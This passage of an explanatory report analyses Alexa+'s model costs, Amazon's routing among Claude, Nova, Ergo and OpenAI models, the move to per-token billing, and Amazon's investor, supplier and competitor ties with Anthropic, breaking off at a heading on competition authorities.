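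To save money, Amazon planned to send more requests to its own models and move some specialised functions from Claude Sonnet to in-house systems, while keeping Claude for complex reasoning. It also planned to remove unnecessary model calls, use deterministic software for requests that need no LLM, and reuse more answers. Reusing an answer saves more than the prompt caching that Tran described, which only avoids reprocessing the model's instructions. If two customers ask for the capital of Peru, Alexa+ can give the second one the stored answer without running a model, but it can't do this when they ask what is on their calendars.

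Together, Amazon expected these changes to more than quadruple the number of customer transactions that a given amount of computing capacity could support. That sounds drastic, but several moderate changes can have this effect. Suppose that 100 requests originally need three calls each, or 300 calls to a large model. Stored answers and deterministic software then deal with 40 of the requests. The other 60 need two calls each, making 120, and half of those calls go to a model that needs a fifth of the computing. The work is now equivalent to

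60 + 60 × 0.2 = 72 large-model calls,

and 300 / 72 is about 4.2. In this invented case, the large model still receives 60 calls, enough to handle the hardest 30 requests entirely.

Most of these measures needn't make Alexa+ worse. A stored answer to a question about Peru is as good as a new one, and deterministic software is more reliable than an LLM at repeating a fixed action. Moving a function from Claude to a weaker model is riskier. It amounts to giving cost more weight in the routing formula, and whether customers notice depends on how well Amazon tests each function before moving it.

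A cheap model can also cause losses that don't appear in the computing budget. A pre-release tester said Alexa+ killed their fish by turning off the tank's filter, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*. There is no indication of which model was responsible, and Claude might have made the same mistake. But if the model was cheap, the request would count as a success in a budget that measures only dollars per user.

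### Moonraker

While Amazon was looking for savings, it was also planning Moonraker, a more expensive Alexa agent that would, for example, book a ride and text a friend in response to a single request. Amazon had used a very similar example, booking lunch and sending a text message, for Alexa+ itself in February 2025. Either Alexa+ handles such requests less well than that example suggested, or Amazon intends Moonraker for much longer ones.

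A planning document from early 2026 estimated that Moonraker would cost more than $100 million that year in GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. It called the project the "highest cost" new initiative in Alexa+ and raised the possibility of delaying it or scaling it back. Some Amazon leaders thought the Alexa team had already overspent on models. Amazon declined to comment.

The sum is only about 6% of the $1.7 billion forecast, so most of the expense came from running the assistant that customers already had. Moonraker would presumably cost more after a full release. The Next Web reports that Amazon had lined up "hundreds" of Nvidia GPUs for it. Even divided among 1,000 GPUs, the sum would be more than $100,000 per GPU for the year, which seems high. The hundreds of GPUs may therefore have been for testing, with more to be added later.

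Long tasks are expensive partly because the model has to keep rereading what it has done. Suppose that each call includes 3,000 tokens of instructions and that every completed step adds 500 tokens of results to the next prompt. A task with ten steps then requires the model to read

10 × 3,000 + 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 52,500 tokens.

That is 17.5 times as many as a one-step task, though the task has only ten times as many steps. Caching only reduces the cost of rereading, and an agent that makes a mistake may have to repeat steps.

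*Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failed job, unrelated to Alexa, on which Amazon spent $1.8 million. That was 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000. A household request would cost far less, but Alexa+ handles so many that even a small overrun on each would add up.

In tests of Moonraker, engineers used one of Anthropic's Sonnet models for advanced reasoning and visual responses. At about the same time, the Alexa team was planning to move some specialised functions off Sonnet. The two decisions are compatible if Amazon wants to pay for Claude only where its own models fall short. Amazon's Claude bill could rise even if Claude handled a smaller share of requests, because one Moonraker task might use as many Claude tokens as dozens of simple commands.

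### From free capacity to a token bill

One source in the February 2025 story carried by NBC Miami said that Amazon's initial investment in Anthropic had included free use of a certain amount of Claude capacity for 18 months. The source said that this period had expired and that the companies were negotiating new terms. Amazon announced the investment in September 2023, so 18 months would have ended in March 2025, which roughly matches the source's account.

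If the source was right, Amazon developed much of Alexa+ while some of its use of Claude was free. Bensinger's sources said that the company turned to Claude because it performed better, but the price may also have helped. The Alexa team may not have benefited directly, since other parts of Amazon could have used up the allowance, or AWS could have charged the team for Claude anyway.

Amazon later paid Anthropic by the computing hour. In June 2026, The Information's *Amazon Could Pay More for Anthropic Technology Under New Deal* reported that Anthropic had renegotiated these terms earlier in the year, and that from 2027 Amazon will pay for each token Claude processes in its products. The article, which Parekh quotes at length in *AI: Amazon-Anthropic relationship evolving*, cites two people with knowledge of the discussions. Its examples of Amazon products that use Claude are Alexa for Shopping,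 the coding tool Kiro and the workplace assistant Quick, but not Alexa+. The new terms probably apply to Alexa+ too, since they cover Anthropic's models in Amazon's products generally, but no one has confirmed this.

The Information reported that the change would make Claude more expensive for Amazon. An Amazon spokesperson said it was "incorrect" that changes from the companies' "expanded collaboration" would increase its costs. The spokesperson may have been referring to all the new terms together, in which case token billing might cost more by itself while a discount or another benefit offset the increase. The spokesperson may also have meant that the token prices are low enough that Amazon's costs wouldn't rise.

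An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the cost of getting work done with Claude falls with every generation, and that the company had greatly reduced the price of Opus, its larger model, in November 2025. Both statements could be true even if Amazon pays more in 2027 than it would have paid for the same models under hourly pricing.

In late 2025 or early 2026, before the new contract terms applied, the Alexa team was over its budget and already planning to move away from Claude. Its managers may have known that a price change was coming, but the overspending was reason enough to act.

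### What each kind of bill rewards

The two methods can produce very different bills for the same work. As an example with invented prices, suppose a server running Claude costs Amazon $60 an hour, however busy it is, and the alternative costs $4 per million tokens.

| Time | Tokens processed in one hour | Bill by the hour | Bill by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 5 million | $60 | $20 |
| Afternoon | 15 million | $60 | $60 |
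| Early evening | 25 million | $60 | $100 |

Hourly billing is cheaper when the server processes more than 15 million tokens an hour, and token billing is cheaper below that. Alexa+ probably gets few requests overnight, so token billing might save Amazon money if the servers sit idle during those hours. If Amazon can fill those hours with work from other products, hourly billing is cheaper, and the people who spoke to The Information would be right to expect higher costs under token billing.

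The billing method also changes Amazon's incentives. With hourly billing, Amazon saves money by fitting more requests onto each server. Extra requests in a quiet hour cost nothing more, so it might as well let Claude check a smaller model's answer or start work on a guess. With token billing, it pays for every check and every discarded guess, even in quiet hours.

Shorter prompts become more valuable too. If Amazon cuts tokens by 20%, the early-evening token bill falls from $100 to $80. The hourly bill stays at $60 unless Amazon saves enough capacity to give up a server. In the earlier 1-cent call, the prompt accounts for about 93% of the cost, so for short commands Amazon would save more by trimming its instructions than by shortening Claude's replies. In a long conversation, reply length matters more because each token Claude writes costs five times as much as one it reads.

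The Alexa team's plan to quadruple the transactions per unit of computing capacity suits hourly billing. Some of the planned measures, such as storing answers and removing unnecessary calls, would also reduce what Amazon pays if it is billed by the token. But if engineers made the same Claude calls run twice as fast on the same chips, Amazon would save money under hourly billing, while under token billing it would save only if Anthropic lowered its prices.

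The Next Web reported in June that Amazon had recently scrapped an internal leaderboard that encouraged employees to use as many AI tokens as they could. The leaderboard would have become expensive with a supplier that charges for each token.

The change could also lead Amazon to route more requests to Nova, even if Claude's average cost stays the same. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, explains that a cloud company serving its own model has mostly fixed costs, such as wear on its chips, buildings and electricity. When Amazon has spare capacity on its Nova servers, moving a request there from Claude saves the whole token price and adds almost no expense. Under hourly billing, the move would save money only if Amazon could also reduce the Claude hours it pays for.

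At the busiest times, cost can favour Claude instead. If the Nova servers are full, Amazon can either buy more chips that will sit idle at night or send the extra requests to Claude and pay only for the tokens. A router that tracks costs closely might therefore send the same request to Claude more often at dinner time than at midnight. It is unknown whether Amazon does anything like this, and customers might find the change in behaviour odd.

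### Distilling Claude

A more lasting way to cut the bill is to distil Claude into a smaller model. Some Amazon engineers did this because they feared Anthropic's models would become more expensive, according to a person involved in the work whom The Information interviewed. The person said employees had also distilled models for other reasons. One may be control, since engineers can adapt a small model of their own as much as they like, while the article reports that they have been limited in how far they can customise Claude.

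To use distillation for Alexa+, engineers could collect a million typical requests and have Claude choose the right API call and parameters for each. They would then train a small model to give the same answers, test it on requests left out of the training, and use it for that kind of task. At 1 cent per call, Claude's answers would cost about $10,000. If customers make 100 million requests a day, Alexa+ receives a million roughly every 14 minutes, so Amazon would quickly recover its money, even after paying for the training.

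However, the small model mainly learns to handle the kinds of request in its training data. It might handle timers and music as well as Claude does but fail on an unusual request about a dog's lunch. Distillation is therefore most useful for the routine work that Amazon already wanted to move off Claude. Someone also has to produce new examples whenever an API changes.

The claim that Amazon has the right to do this comes from a single anonymous source, who told The Information that the company has "some rights" to use Anthropic's models to build small ones for "internal use cases". The Decoder compares this to Apple's arrangement with Google over its Gemini models. The right would be unusual among AWS customers. Bedrock's distillation service supports only Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama models, so outside businesses can't use it to distil Claude.

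Whether Amazon can use a model distilled from Claude in Alexa+ depends on what "internal" means in the agreement. The word could cover anything Amazon runs itself, including a consumer product, and exclude only models it sells to others through Bedrock. It could also cover only tools for Amazon's own employees, in which case using a distilled model to answer millions of households would break the agreement. Anthropic has a financial interest in the narrower meaning, because Amazon no longer pays it by the token for routine requests that the distilled model handles.

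## Whether Amazon can replace the models behind Alexa+

Amazon has already replaced Claude for some Alexa+ tasks, according to internal documents that TechNews summarised. Removing Claude completely would be harder, because Amazon would need another model that can handle difficult requests. Amazon executives call Alexa+ "model-agnostic", which can make the models sound more interchangeable than they are.

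### What "model-agnostic" means

A product is model-agnostic if its developers can replace its model without rebuilding the rest. Rausch used the term when Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025. He told TechRadar that the Alexa team had access to "the full suite" of models on Bedrock, and he told VentureBeat that Amazon could add other models, at least those on Bedrock, to the two families it was using.

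Saying that Amazon can replace the models behind Alexa+ could mean only that the software can send a request to a different model. It could also mean that a different model would do the job equally well, or that Amazon has the rights and computing capacity to use that model for millions of households. Any of these can be true without the others.

There is good evidence that the software can call other models. Bedrock offers them through one interface, and Tran said his team could switch models while Alexa+ was running. But calling another model is the easiest part of replacing one. Bedrock will send a prompt about Daisy's lunch to any model in its catalogue, even one that can't create the right reminder.

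How well a replacement would perform depends on the task. Many models can turn on a lamp, but fewer can plan a trip with several bookings. Amazon's managers apparently agreed, since the cost documents describe plans to take some specialised functions away from Claude but keep it for complex reasoning.

Computing capacity could be a problem even if Nova is good enough to replace Claude. In the invented example given earlier, Nova handled 70% of conversations but processed only 35,000 tokens, while Claude processed 150,000. If Amazon moved everything to Nova, Nova would have to process 185,000 tokens, more than five times its previous load. Claude already runs in Amazon's data centres, so the chips exist, but Anthropic may want them for its other customers.

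### What a swap involves

Suppose Amazon wants to move restaurant bookings from Claude to another model. Its engineers have probably adjusted the prompt many times to correct Claude's mistakes. The new model will make different mistakes, so it won't need some of the old instructions. Tran found that even correct instructions reduced accuracy if the model didn't need them.

The new model may also divide text into tokens differently, which makes price lists misleading. If it charges 10% less per token but needs 15% more tokens for the same prompt and reply, the cost is

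0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035

times the old one. Amazon would pay 3.5% more for what looked like a discount. The engineers would also have to check whether their shortened device names still save tokens, and the software would have to build a new prompt cache, because one model can't use another's saved results.

When Amazon replaces a model, it also has to repeat the fine-tuning, including any that gives the model Alexa's personality. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and those changes don't carry over to a different model, though Amazon can reuse the training examples.

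How much of this training Amazon can do depends on the supplier. Siegler's *Alexa+ Plus ChatGPT?* quotes a report in The Information that Amazon's employees can't fine-tune Claude any further than Anthropic's other customers can, and that OpenAI is generally less restrictive. Anthropic's limit probably makes Claude easier to replace, since Amazon can't have put much Alexa-specific training into it. The limit also gives Amazon a reason to replace Claude.

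Then the engineers have to test the new model. Suppose Claude books the right table 97% of the time and the replacement manages 96%. If each model gets its own random sample of requests, Amazon needs about 5,300 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level). That many requests are easy to collect for a popular feature, but rare failures are harder to find. If the new model unlocks the wrong door once in 10,000 requests, a test of 5,300 has a 59% chance of including no such error.

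The clearer APIs that Tran's team designed should make a swap easier, since they are likely to help any model. Amazon has probably had practice too, because Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since work on Alexa+ began, and moving from one to the next is a smaller version of the same process.

Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* describes a year of joint work, but the teams were building a new product during that time, so the year is a poor guide to how long it would take to replace one model in a finished assistant.

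### Nova as a replacement

Amazon unveiled the Nova family in December 2024, shortly after investing another $4 billion in Anthropic. Goldman (2024), in *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*, explained why Amazon would build models that compete with Claude. Amazon did not want to depend on Anthropic or any other company, and it wanted to lower its prices, which would be harder if it could offer only Anthropic's models. It also wanted to generate video, which Claude couldn't do.

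Amazon advertised Nova as 75% cheaper than the leading competitors. Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's work on advanced AI, told Goldman that every team at the company could use the new models, including the one rebuilding Alexa. Jassy said at the launch that Amazon's own developers were already using Claude, Meta's Llama, models from the French company Mistral and some they had built themselves. This had surprised him at first, but he had concluded that no single model would suit everyone.

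The second generation, Nova 2, followed in December 2025. *Amazon Steps Forward*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that a preview of Nova 2 Pro equalled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks in Amazon's own tests. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, which the article discloses. Anthropic has since released a newer Sonnet model, so the result shows how close Nova came to Claude a year ago.

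The testing firm Artificial Analysis combined ten benchmarks into one score. Nova 2 Pro scored 62 with a medium amount of reasoning before answering and 42 with none. Nova Premier, a first-generation model, had scored 32, and the leader at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 73. The score of 42 may be more relevant to Alexa+, because Amazon switches off visible reasoning there to save time. Claude would presumably also score lower without reasoning, so a fair comparison for a voice assistant would test both models without it.

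Nova 2 Pro did especially well on tasks similar to those Alexa+ handles. It tied for first place with 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which tests how well a model solves customers' problems for a simulated phone company, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on a test of following instructions. These results make it a plausible replacement for Claude on many requests, though neither test involves background noise or a user's smart-home devices.

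The savings depend heavily on which Nova model can do the job. The table uses public prices for a call with 3,000 tokens of cached instructions, 200 tokens of new text and a 50-token reply. The Claude figures again include an assumed 90% discount on cached instructions.

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Cost of 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | $0.30 | $0.03 | $2.50 | $0.28 |
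| Nova 2 Pro | $1.25 | $0.31 | $10 | $1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 | $0.30 | $15 | $2.25 |

Replacing Sonnet with Nova 2 Pro would save about a quarter at these prices, while Nova 2 Lite would save almost 90%. However, *Amazon Steps Forward* compares Lite with Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, not Sonnet. Lite is therefore a better candidate for routine requests than for the ones Amazon planned to leave with Claude. Amazon's own costs will differ from these prices, especially for models it runs itself.

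The family also includes Nova 2 Sonic, which takes in and produces speech directly. This could reduce delays, since Alexa+ would no longer need separate software to turn speech into text and the reply back into speech. Sonic can also call tools without interrupting a conversation. *Amazon Steps Forward* lists call-centre and telephone products that work with Sonic but does not mention Alexa+, so it doesn't show whether the assistant uses the model.

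### Amazon cuts back Nova

DeSantis acknowledged in June 2026 that Amazon's models had trailed the best on the "largest, most demanding workloads", Stan reported. Few requests to a smart speaker are that demanding. He hoped that Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year".

Six weeks later, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line, naming Premier, Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas (Constantin, 2026). Some employees said these models were in "KTLO" ("keep the lights on") mode.

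*算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that Amazon would continue to support Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, the browser agent Nova Act and Nova Forge, a service for customising models. Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon had compared with Claude Sonnet, appears in neither list. Employees also complained of uncertainty about the Nova family's direction.

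Amazon had laid off part of its advanced-AI division the week before and closed a research lab that was less than two years old. It moved people and computing power to Frontier Model Research, a group led by Pieter Abbeel that was building a new flagship model for the autumn. Abbeel had joined when Amazon acquired his robotics startup's technology and staff.

An Amazon spokesperson replied that AI models were still among the company's most important work and that it supports models as long as customers rely on them. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026), the company also said that its range of models changes with customers' needs and that it helps customers move to newer ones. Amazon did not dispute in either statement that it had stopped investing in the four models.

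Nothing published so far appears to link these cuts to Alexa+. Their effect depends on which Nova models Alexa+ uses, and Amazon has never named them. If it uses Nova 2 Lite for simple requests, little would need to change. If it uses Premier for harder requests, those would still work, but Premier would fall further behind Claude until Amazon replaced it.

Alexa+ illustrates stories that children make up with it. Rausch would not tell TechRadar which model generates the pictures, only that it was one of those on Bedrock. If it was Canvas, Amazon may also eventually have to find another image model that is safe for children.

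The Alexa team had planned to rely more on in-house models, but within months Amazon stopped developing most of the Nova range. The plan can still work for timers and music, which don't need a model that improves every year. For complex requests, the cuts made Alexa+ more dependent on either Claude or whatever Abbeel's group produced.

### Ergo

The group's work probably led to Ergo, which Amazon introduced at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. Ergo is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and modify it. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and that Amazon designed it for software engineering and for agents that work on long tasks. Amazon said that Ergo came first or second on several benchmarks and was twice as fast as comparable models. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera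 that it "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

Ergo would remove most of the problems with rights. Amazon can fine-tune it freely, train smaller models on its outputs and put the result in any product, without having to clarify with Anthropic what "internal use" means. It is less clear how well Ergo would work in a voice assistant. A model that is good at repairing software may not be good at choosing the right song, and Amazon compared Ergo's speed with that of similar models, which are probably much slower than the small models suited to simple requests such as switching on lights.

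Ergo seems better suited to long jobs like those Amazon plans for Moonraker, where customers may accept a wait of several minutes. Amazon could also distil it into a small model for everyday requests. There is no public sign yet that Amazon intends to do either, and by early December Ergo had been out for only a few days.

### OpenAI as another supplier

In early February 2026, Gardizy, Perloff and Efrati reported in *Amazon Discusses Getting Special Access to OpenAI Tech* that while Amazon was considering investing tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, the two companies were also discussing custom models for Amazon's products. OpenAI might have to assign its own researchers and engineers to the work. One of the reporters' two sources said that Alexa could use the models and that both companies might have to adjust them to respond as Amazon wanted.

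CNBC soon reported similar talks, saying that Amazon might invest up to $50 billion and that Jassy and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were personally involved (summarised in eWeek's *Amazon Explores $50B OpenAI Deal to Power Alexa*, 2026). The reports came out the same week Amazon opened Alexa+ to all US customers.

Goldman (2026), in *Hey Alexa—Amazon may be teaming up with OpenAI*, asked whether OpenAI could solve Alexa's long-standing problems. She quoted a tester who had asked Alexa+ to turn off a light. Alexa+ switched off the whole power strip, and the tester's fish died. A better model might have recognised that the request was for one light. But if the household information in its prompt listed the strip as a single lamp, even an excellent one could have made the same mistake.

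Amazon and OpenAI announced their agreement on 27 February. Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the two companies would develop customised models for Amazon's "customer-facing applications" to complement Nova, and that Amazon's teams could tailor them for products and agents that serve customers directly. The description fits Alexa+ well, but the announcement does not name it. Amazon's developers would have the option of using the models, but no particular product is committed to them.

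OpenAI's models became available in preview on Bedrock on 28 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). The day before, OpenAI and Microsoft had revised an agreement that required developers to use Microsoft's cloud for most OpenAI services. Alexa+ could now easily reach OpenAI's models, and Rausch's condition that a model be on Bedrock no longer ruled them out.

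The Next Web reported in June that Amazon was considering OpenAI and other suppliers as cheaper alternatives to Claude before Anthropic's token billing begins in 2027. An OpenAI model would save Amazon money only if it cost less for the same finished work, including any repeated attempts, and no public data shows whether it would.

By December, OpenAI (2026) had reported that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. That growth is less impressive because the models had started from nothing and had been there for less than six months. OpenAI also said that AWS engineers were using Codex, its coding tool, to build internal software. This shows that Amazon uses OpenAI's technology internally, but not that it uses it in Alexa+.

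It is therefore unclear whether any OpenAI model serves Alexa+ customers. Amazon's wording doesn't rule it out, because both the company's 2025 article and AWS name Nova and Claude only as examples. Siegler expected Amazon to advertise an OpenAI-powered Alexa, and after an investment of this size it probably would. Amazon's silence is a weak sign that it has not switched to OpenAI's models, though it might also stay quiet while testing them on a small share of requests.

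If Amazon replaced Claude with an OpenAI model, it could customise the model more freely and negotiate prices with Anthropic from a stronger position. But it would still depend on an outside company for the hardest requests, and it would have to redo much of the work of fitting a model to Alexa.

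## Amazon as Anthropic's investor, supplier, customer and competitor

Most of Amazon's business with Anthropic would continue even if Amazon removed Claude from Alexa+. Amazon owns part of the company, rents computers to it, sells Claude to other businesses and builds models that compete with Claude. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November 2026 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

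### The investment

Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and it added another $4 billion in November 2024. In April 2026, it agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, "tied to certain commercial milestones". It paid the first $5 billion of the later investment within weeks. By the end of June, it had invested a total of $18 billion and could invest another $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

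Amazon's announcement did not explain the milestones. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, draws on Amazon's quarterly report and describes them as Amazon's own deliveries of computing capacity. If that is right, Amazon makes more money available to Anthropic as it delivers more of the computers that Anthropic has to pay for.

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and its next $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock. Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing, still generally without votes, while an entity called Founder LLC would hold 50.1% of the voting power. Amazon therefore can't use its shares to make Anthropic charge less for Claude or let the Alexa team fine-tune it more freely, and has to negotiate for those things as a customer.

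Amazon's valuation of its stake in Anthropic rose from $74.2 billion in a filing for the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) to $190.4 billion in June (Bishop, 2026, *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?*). Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its IPO and began trading on 19 November. The opening price of $111.50 briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and the shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the closing price, a 14.7% stake would be worth roughly $250 billion, depending on which shares are counted.

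### Gains that nobody paid in cash

When a funding round sets a new price for Anthropic's shares, Amazon revalues its Anthropic preferred stock and counts the increase as income. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, mostly from Anthropic. Its operating income, from its shops, cloud and other businesses, was $27.5 billion. At a 21% tax rate, about $42 billion of the non-operating income would remain, or two-thirds of the quarter's net income of $62.6 billion.

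S&P Global (2026) concluded that the gain had inflated earnings per share and that operating income was a cleaner measure. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* had made a similar complaint about the first quarter, when the gain was $16.8 billion. These critics are right about net income, but Amazon disclosed the source of the gains in its results, so anyone can subtract them.

The gains can also make a later quarter look worse by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's operating income rose by 55%, yet Amazon's net income fell by 2.4%. Amazon attributed the fall mainly to a $9.5 billion gain from Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, a fall in their price could also reduce Amazon's profit.

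Amazon's stake in Anthropic grew by about $116 billion between March and June, of which $10 billion was new investment. Amazon reported only half of the remaining $106 billion as income, probably because accounting rules keep most changes in the value of convertible notes out of net income until the notes become shares.

Anthropic, by contrast, reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and attributed $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar obligations. The rise in Anthropic's value therefore produced a large profit for Amazon and most of Anthropic's loss, but neither involved a payment between the two companies.

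### What Anthropic buys from Amazon

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) over ten years. Its prospectus puts the minimum at $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as Amazon delivers it.

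The agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Data-centre companies measure capacity by the electricity it draws, and 1 gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The $110 billion is a minimum, so Anthropic could end up spending much more.

Much of this capacity will use Trainium, a line of AI chips that Amazon designs as an alternative to Nvidia's. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and has committed to the next two generations of Trainium. Its engineers talk almost daily with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design company, about how to improve the chips.

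This help may be worth a lot to Amazon apart from the rent. A company that trains some of the world's best models on a new chip will find the chip's faults, and the company's success makes the chip easier to sell. OpenAI has also committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027, according to Amazon's first-quarter results. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

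Spread evenly over ten years, $110 billion is $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annual revenue of $184 billion. Losing that revenue would hurt AWS, but not severely.

Anthropic also buys computing from other companies. Its minimum commitment to Google, $121.3 billion, is larger than its minimum commitment to AWS, and it has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Bishop found that Anthropic's computing deals total more than $750 billion, with more going to Google's chips and to Elon Musk's SpaceX than to Amazon. The AWS minimum is less than 15% of that total. In April, Amazon called AWS Anthropic's "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". That may have fairly described AWS's work then, but the commitments suggest that AWS will be one of several very large suppliers.

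### Selling Claude and using it

When a business buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft together brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon says more than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS, so it probably accounts for a large part of these sales.

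PitchBook sees this as a risk for Anthropic. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and, according to PitchBook, its largest sources of revenue, so if either lost interest, Anthropic would lose both investment and sales. The investment risk has shrunk since Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sales risk remains, although businesses that rely on Claude could buy it directly from Anthropic if AWS stopped promoting it.

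Amazon is Anthropic's customer for Alexa+ and pays it an undisclosed amount for Claude. Amazon also uses Claude in products for businesses, including Kiro, Quick and the call-centre service Connect.

Alexa+ can't be a large part of Anthropic's income, however. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, even if it received the whole $1.7 billion forecast for the assistant's cloud computing that year, which also has to cover Nova, storage and ordinary software, that would be only about 5% of its annual revenue.

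### Competing with each other

Amazon and Anthropic also compete for customers on Bedrock, where a business can choose Nova or Claude for the same job. Amazon keeps the whole payment if the business chooses Nova, but it also benefits from a Claude sale because it gets a fee, may rent Anthropic the computers that run the model, and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon therefore loses much less when a customer chooses Claude than a rival without these ties would.

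Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several, sometimes in a single application. He has an interest in predicting this, since Amazon sells access to many models and its own have trailed the best. But Amazon did build Alexa+ this way, using several models in one product. With Ergo, Amazon is also competing more directly with Anthropic in coding, where Claude is especially strong.

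Anthropic's assistant, also called Claude, competes with Alexa+ for people who want help with homework, travel plans or general questions. It overlaps most with the free text chat on Alexa.com and least with Alexa+ in the kitchen, where Alexa already controls the lights and music.

Refusing to supply Alexa+, a rival assistant, would probably not bring Anthropic many customers, because Amazon could use another model. Supplying it may not give Anthropic data for improving its own assistant, either. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), companies whose models run on Bedrock have no access to customers' content. If Alexa+ uses Bedrock on these terms, Anthropic can't study what families ask their speakers.

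### One dollar's trip through AWS

Suppose Amazon invests $1 in Anthropic, which spends all of it on AWS. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS kept about 39 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit. The table assumes that AWS earns the same margin on Anthropic's spending as on the rest of its revenue, and that Amazon pays all its costs in cash at once.

| Step | Amazon's cash | What Amazon records |
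|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys Anthropic shares | −$1.00 | An asset worth $1.00 |
| Anthropic pays AWS | +$1.00 | Revenue of $1.00 |
| Amazon pays to run the computers | −$0.61 | Costs of $0.61 |
| Total | −$0.61 | An asset worth $1.00 and a profit of $0.39 |

Amazon reports a sale and a profit even though it ends up with 61 cents less cash and no outside customer has paid for anything. The investment doesn't reduce its profit, because Amazon has exchanged cash for shares. The main criticism of circular deals is that such sales can make demand for cloud computing look stronger than it is. If investors respond by valuing Anthropic more highly, Amazon can also report a gain on the shares.

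The profit is real only if the shares are worth what Amazon paid, which depends on what Anthropic does with the computers. If Anthropic uses them to answer questions for businesses that pay for Claude, money comes in from outside the two companies. But Amazon has in effect paid for its own sales if Anthropic leaves the computers idle or gives Claude away at a loss for years.

Evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that Anthropic's customers, rather than its investors, have paid for most of its computing. Parekh noted after reading the prospectus that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion. On balance, Anthropic had therefore used only about $10 billion of its investors'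 money.

The criticism was stronger a few years ago. If Anthropic gained $3.9 billion in early 2026 and was still $10 billion down, it must have been about $14 billion down at the end of 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion by then. Investors, including Amazon, clearly paid for much of the computing Anthropic bought while Alexa+ was in development.

Even if Amazon invests everything it has offered, a total of $33 billion, Anthropic will need at least $77 billion from customers or other investors to meet its $110 billion AWS commitment.

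Jassy answers doubts about demand by saying that customers are "gobbling up" capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). As the seller, he has an interest in saying so, but 39% growth in AWS's sales supports him. He doesn't establish whether those customers can keep paying. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Over ten years that would be $80 billion a year, about two and a half times Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue. Anthropic doesn't earn that much yet, but it is growing quickly and may well do so.

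Amazon has to build the data centres first. It expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and in the year to September it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Amazon would have unused computers, fewer Bedrock sales and a less valuable stake in Anthropic at the same time. This risk seems more serious for Amazon shareholders than a flattering revenue figure.

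### What competition authorities found

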